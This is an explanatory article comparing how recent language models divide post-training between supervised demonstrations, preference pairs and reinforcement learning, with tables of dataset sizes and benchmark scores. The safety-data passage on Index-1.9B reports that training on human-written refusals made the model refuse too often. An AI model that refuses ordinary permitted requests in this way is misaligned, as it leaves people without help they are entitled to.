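The table compares nine pipelines. One is from *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of models that a Japanese research group built from scratch. Another is from *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Olmo 3 has two rows because the Think version writes out long reasoning before it answers and the Instruct version answers directly.

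| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | Other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 prompts, with answers by contractors | 33,000 prompts, with model answers ranked by contractors | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540, from vendors' annotators | About 1.4 million human comparisons | Reinforcement learning with reward models |
| Zephyr (2023) | About 200,000, from ChatGPT | 64,000 prompts, with other models' answers rated by GPT-4 | None |
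| Llama 3 (2024) | Total unpublished, mostly from models | Total unpublished, human comparisons | Six rounds of SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 940,000, from people and models | 271,000 prompts, with models' answers rated by GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2,268,468, mostly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000 pairs, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | Reinforcement learning, 104,869 prompts |
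| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | 2,152,112, mostly from models | 259,922 pairs, from models | Reinforcement learning, 171,950 prompts |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 3.77 million after filtering, mostly from gpt-oss-120b | 154,561 pairs of its own answers, scored by gpt-oss-120b | None |
| Index-1.9B (2026 report) | Fewer than 100,000 | More than 100,000 pairs | None |

The Tülu 3 figures for demonstrations come from a later study by Djuhera and colleagues, and those for preference data come from one by Geng and colleagues. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives the share of each type of data but no totals, so outsiders can't tell which set was larger.

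InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Index-1.9B had a smaller supervised dataset than preference dataset, out of the eight pipelines with counts for both datasets. The other five had more demonstrations than preference pairs, from about three per pair for Zephyr to 24 for LLM-jp-4. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so by the end of SFT it had trained on about 4.4 million demonstrations, or 17 per pair.

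These counts overstate how varied the demonstrations are. About 62% of the Olmo 3 Think set comes from sources that repeat each prompt with different answers. The set's largest source has 753,000 maths solutions but covers only about 47,000 problems, with 16 solutions for each. LLM-jp-4's demonstrations often repeat a prompt with low, medium and high reasoning effort.

LLM-jp-4 also trained on only part of its 3.77 million examples. Liu and colleagues joined the examples into chunks of about 65,000 tokens and used a limited number of chunks from each source. If the examples are spread evenly over the chunks, the model trained on about 1.9 million of them, which is still 12 for each preference pair.

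The two stages look closer in number of weight updates. Two passes over LLM-jp-4's demonstrations took about 2,600 updates, and two passes over the 8B model's preference pairs took about 1,200. But DPO's peak learning rate was 44 times lower, so each DPO update probably changed the model much less.

### A small supervised set after a large hidden one

Index-1.9B is weaker evidence for this pattern than its dataset sizes suggest. Its report appeared in July 2026 but compares the model only with models from 2024 or earlier, so its training recipe is probably about two years old.

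The model's developers collected more than ten million Chinese and English instructions with answers. They used clustering and a reward model to select a small, varied set, then added examples of tasks the fine-tuned model did badly on. The final set had fewer than 100,000 demonstrations.

However, the base model had already trained on instruction data near the end of pretraining. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained two versions from the same checkpoint, with instructions making up 7% of the data for one of them. That version scored 28.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MMLU, compared with 12.8% and 43.8% for the other.

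The final phase of the released model's pretraining covered 400 billion tokens. If instruction data made up 7% of this phase too, the base model trained on 28 billion tokens of instruction data. A set of 100,000 demonstrations with 1,000 tokens each would contain only 0.1 billion tokens.

LLM-jp-4 had a similar head start. Half of the 1.26 trillion tokens in its mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT, came from a corpus with many questions and answers. One pass over its SFT data was only 5.4 billion tokens.

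A developer who copies the number of demonstrations from such a model but starts from a base model without this preparation may therefore use too few. Bilibili released Index base models with and without the instruction data, so researchers could measure the difference.

Training on preference pairs improved Index-1.9B only slightly. On an internal test of just over 300 prompts, DPO raised the average score from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3. The writing score rose by 0.124 points and the knowledge score fell by 0.095, though the developers call knowledge essentially unchanged.

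The report is more useful on safety data because it describes an option the developers rejected. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers. The SFT model gave these refusals low probability, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers then used a system prompt to get the SFT model to write its own refusals, which avoided both problems. This fits the earlier evidence that DPO works better when the answers are already fairly likely under the reference model.

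### Why demonstrations now outnumber pairs

One reason is that a strong model can write demonstrations cheaply. At $0.0023 each, the GPT-4o price in the budget sweep, 2.15 million demonstrations would cost about $5,000. Human writers would charge $1.1 million to $2.2 million for the same number, at $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration.

For LLM-jp-4's maths data, the team wrote 2,243 problems by hand and asked gpt-oss-120b for up to 100 variations of each. After removing failures and incorrect solutions, they had about 150,000 problems.

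The large demonstration dataset still includes some small, carefully annotated human-written sets, which a total count of demonstrations doesn't show. For 1,462 safety prompts, Liu and colleagues kept the original answers and had gpt-oss-120b write only the reasoning, then repeated this set 16 times in the training data.

Low prices can't fully explain this, because preference pairs have become cheap too. Most of the preference data for *Olmo 3* needed no judge, since the developers assumed that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They could easily have made millions of pairs this way.

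The team tested different numbers of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell, but scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs, and may have trained the final models on fewer than the published datasets contain.

The older pipelines may have gained more from additional comparisons because they used the comparisons to train a reward model. DPO tunes the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs, so the model can overtrain on them.

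Useful pairs can also be scarce when a model generates the answers itself. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and normally kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For the 8B model, one maths source provided 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort but only 874 at high effort. The high-effort answers may have been too similar in quality, though some pairs may also have differed too much in length.

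### Many skills, and a later stage of reinforcement learning

A general assistant needs demonstrations of many separate skills. About a third of Olmo 3 Instruct's demonstrations, roughly 698,000, come from sources that supplied no preference pairs. These demonstrations cover tool use, logic puzzles and other reasoning problems with checkable answers.

The Olmo 3 team tested how much each skill depends on its own demonstrations by adding one category at a time to a base set of 100,000 examples. Adding maths raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2, adding precise instructions raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1, and adding real user chats raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2. Gains on other tests were mostly smaller, and some scores fell.

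Preference pairs behaved less predictably. For example, using more coding prompts in the preference data made the model worse at coding. If pairs mostly teach a general difference between better and worse answers, a developer can cover many skills with fewer pairs than demonstrations. But tool use and other new formats still need their own demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning is a less convincing explanation for the reversal. It can partly replace preference pairs where a program can check the answer, and Olmo 3 uses it for maths, code and precise instructions. But Zephyr and LLM-jp-4 had no reinforcement learning stage and still used far more demonstrations than pairs, while InstructGPT and Llama 2 used reinforcement learning and had more comparisons than demonstrations. The source of the data fits the table better, since only the pipelines with human-written demonstrations kept the supervised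 set small.

### How the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3 Instruct is a good example of a current pipeline because its developers published the data and tested several choices in the preference stage. They trained it in four steps:

1. They started from the Think model after its SFT stage. In a test on an intermediate 7B version, this raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 after the next step, and the answers stayed short.
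2. They ran SFT on 2.15 million demonstrations without reasoning traces. They replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1 and added 228,000 examples of tool use.
3. They ran DPO on pairs from two main sources, the large and small Qwen3 models and a wider pool of models judged by GPT-4.1. Another 10,000 pairs covered conversations with several turns.
4. They ran reinforcement learning based on GRPO. Programs checked maths, code and precise instructions, while a language model scored general chat.

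The 7B model's scores after each training stage show where it improved:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

DPO produced about two thirds of the total gain in maths and doubled the chat score. Reinforcement learning produced nearly all the gain in following precise instructions and all of the gain in coding. A developer who mainly wanted a better coding model could have seen from the middle column that the preference pairs weren't helping, at least before the last stage.

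For the preference stage, the team's first attempt was to update the method behind their previous model, OLMo 2, with better models writing the answers and a better judge. This gave no improvement over the old pairs. They suspected that the answers had all become too good, leaving little difference within each pair, so they deliberately made the rejected answers worse:

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
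|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Old OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The results support Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis but are harder to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little. Combining both sources raised the average score by 2.8 points over the Qwen3 pairs alone. More than two thirds of that gain came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9, so the benefit is less general than the average suggests.

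The team also capped the difference in length between the two answers in chat pairs at 100 tokens. Without this cap, the chosen answers were often much longer than the rejected ones, and DPO taught the model to write overly long answers. The cap lowered some benchmark scores right after DPO, especially in maths, but gave a better model after reinforcement learning. Choosing the preference data by the scores right after DPO would therefore have led to a worse final model. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning.

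### Would the result be the same without DPO?

The Think model provides a more direct test of whether the preference stage is worthwhile. As mentioned earlier, DPO's benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. The 7B model's averages, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning in the last two rows, show how much of it remained:

| Training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
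| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Most of DPO's 2.6-point advantage therefore remained after the final stage. The version without DPO scored higher on only two of the ten tests, by half a point or less. These are single runs, but the pattern makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning would have made up for the missing preference pairs.

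The DPO model's answers were less varied, as measured by entropy, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts. This higher chance of success probably made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning, for the same reason that Pass@64 predicted the final score in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

### What a developer's report can reveal

The Olmo 3 experiments show that 200,000 preference pairs can improve a model already trained on more than two million demonstrations. None of them varied the total number of demonstrations before DPO, so a tenth as many might have been enough. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results suggest that this reduction would hurt chat performance only a little. It would probably hurt maths and tool use more.

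LLM-jp-4's main results compare the finished models with other developers' models, which is even weaker evidence of what each stage contributes. The models perform about as well as Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b on Japanese tests, so the recipe works, but a different division of the data might have worked just as well.

Developers also choose data for reasons unrelated to performance. Liu and colleagues excluded answers from Claude, Llama and OpenAI's proprietary models because of those models' licence terms. They relied heavily on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to write demonstrations and judge pairs. Under different terms, they might have used other models and collected different amounts of each kind of data.

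A recipe that works on one base model may need changes for another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute adapted the Tülu 3 recipe, developed on Llama 3.1, for its own base models, which needed much higher learning rates for SFT and DPO. Since the best number of preference pairs depends on how strongly each pair changes the model, copying the dataset sizes without retuning the learning rate could give poor results.

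The largest gap in the evidence is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few dataset sizes for their leading models. These companies can afford far more expert annotation than the teams behind most open models. Their supervised sets could be small and expensive, large and synthetic, or a mixture of both. The reversal in the table therefore describes open models trained largely on other models' answers, and it may not hold for companies that pay experts to write answers.
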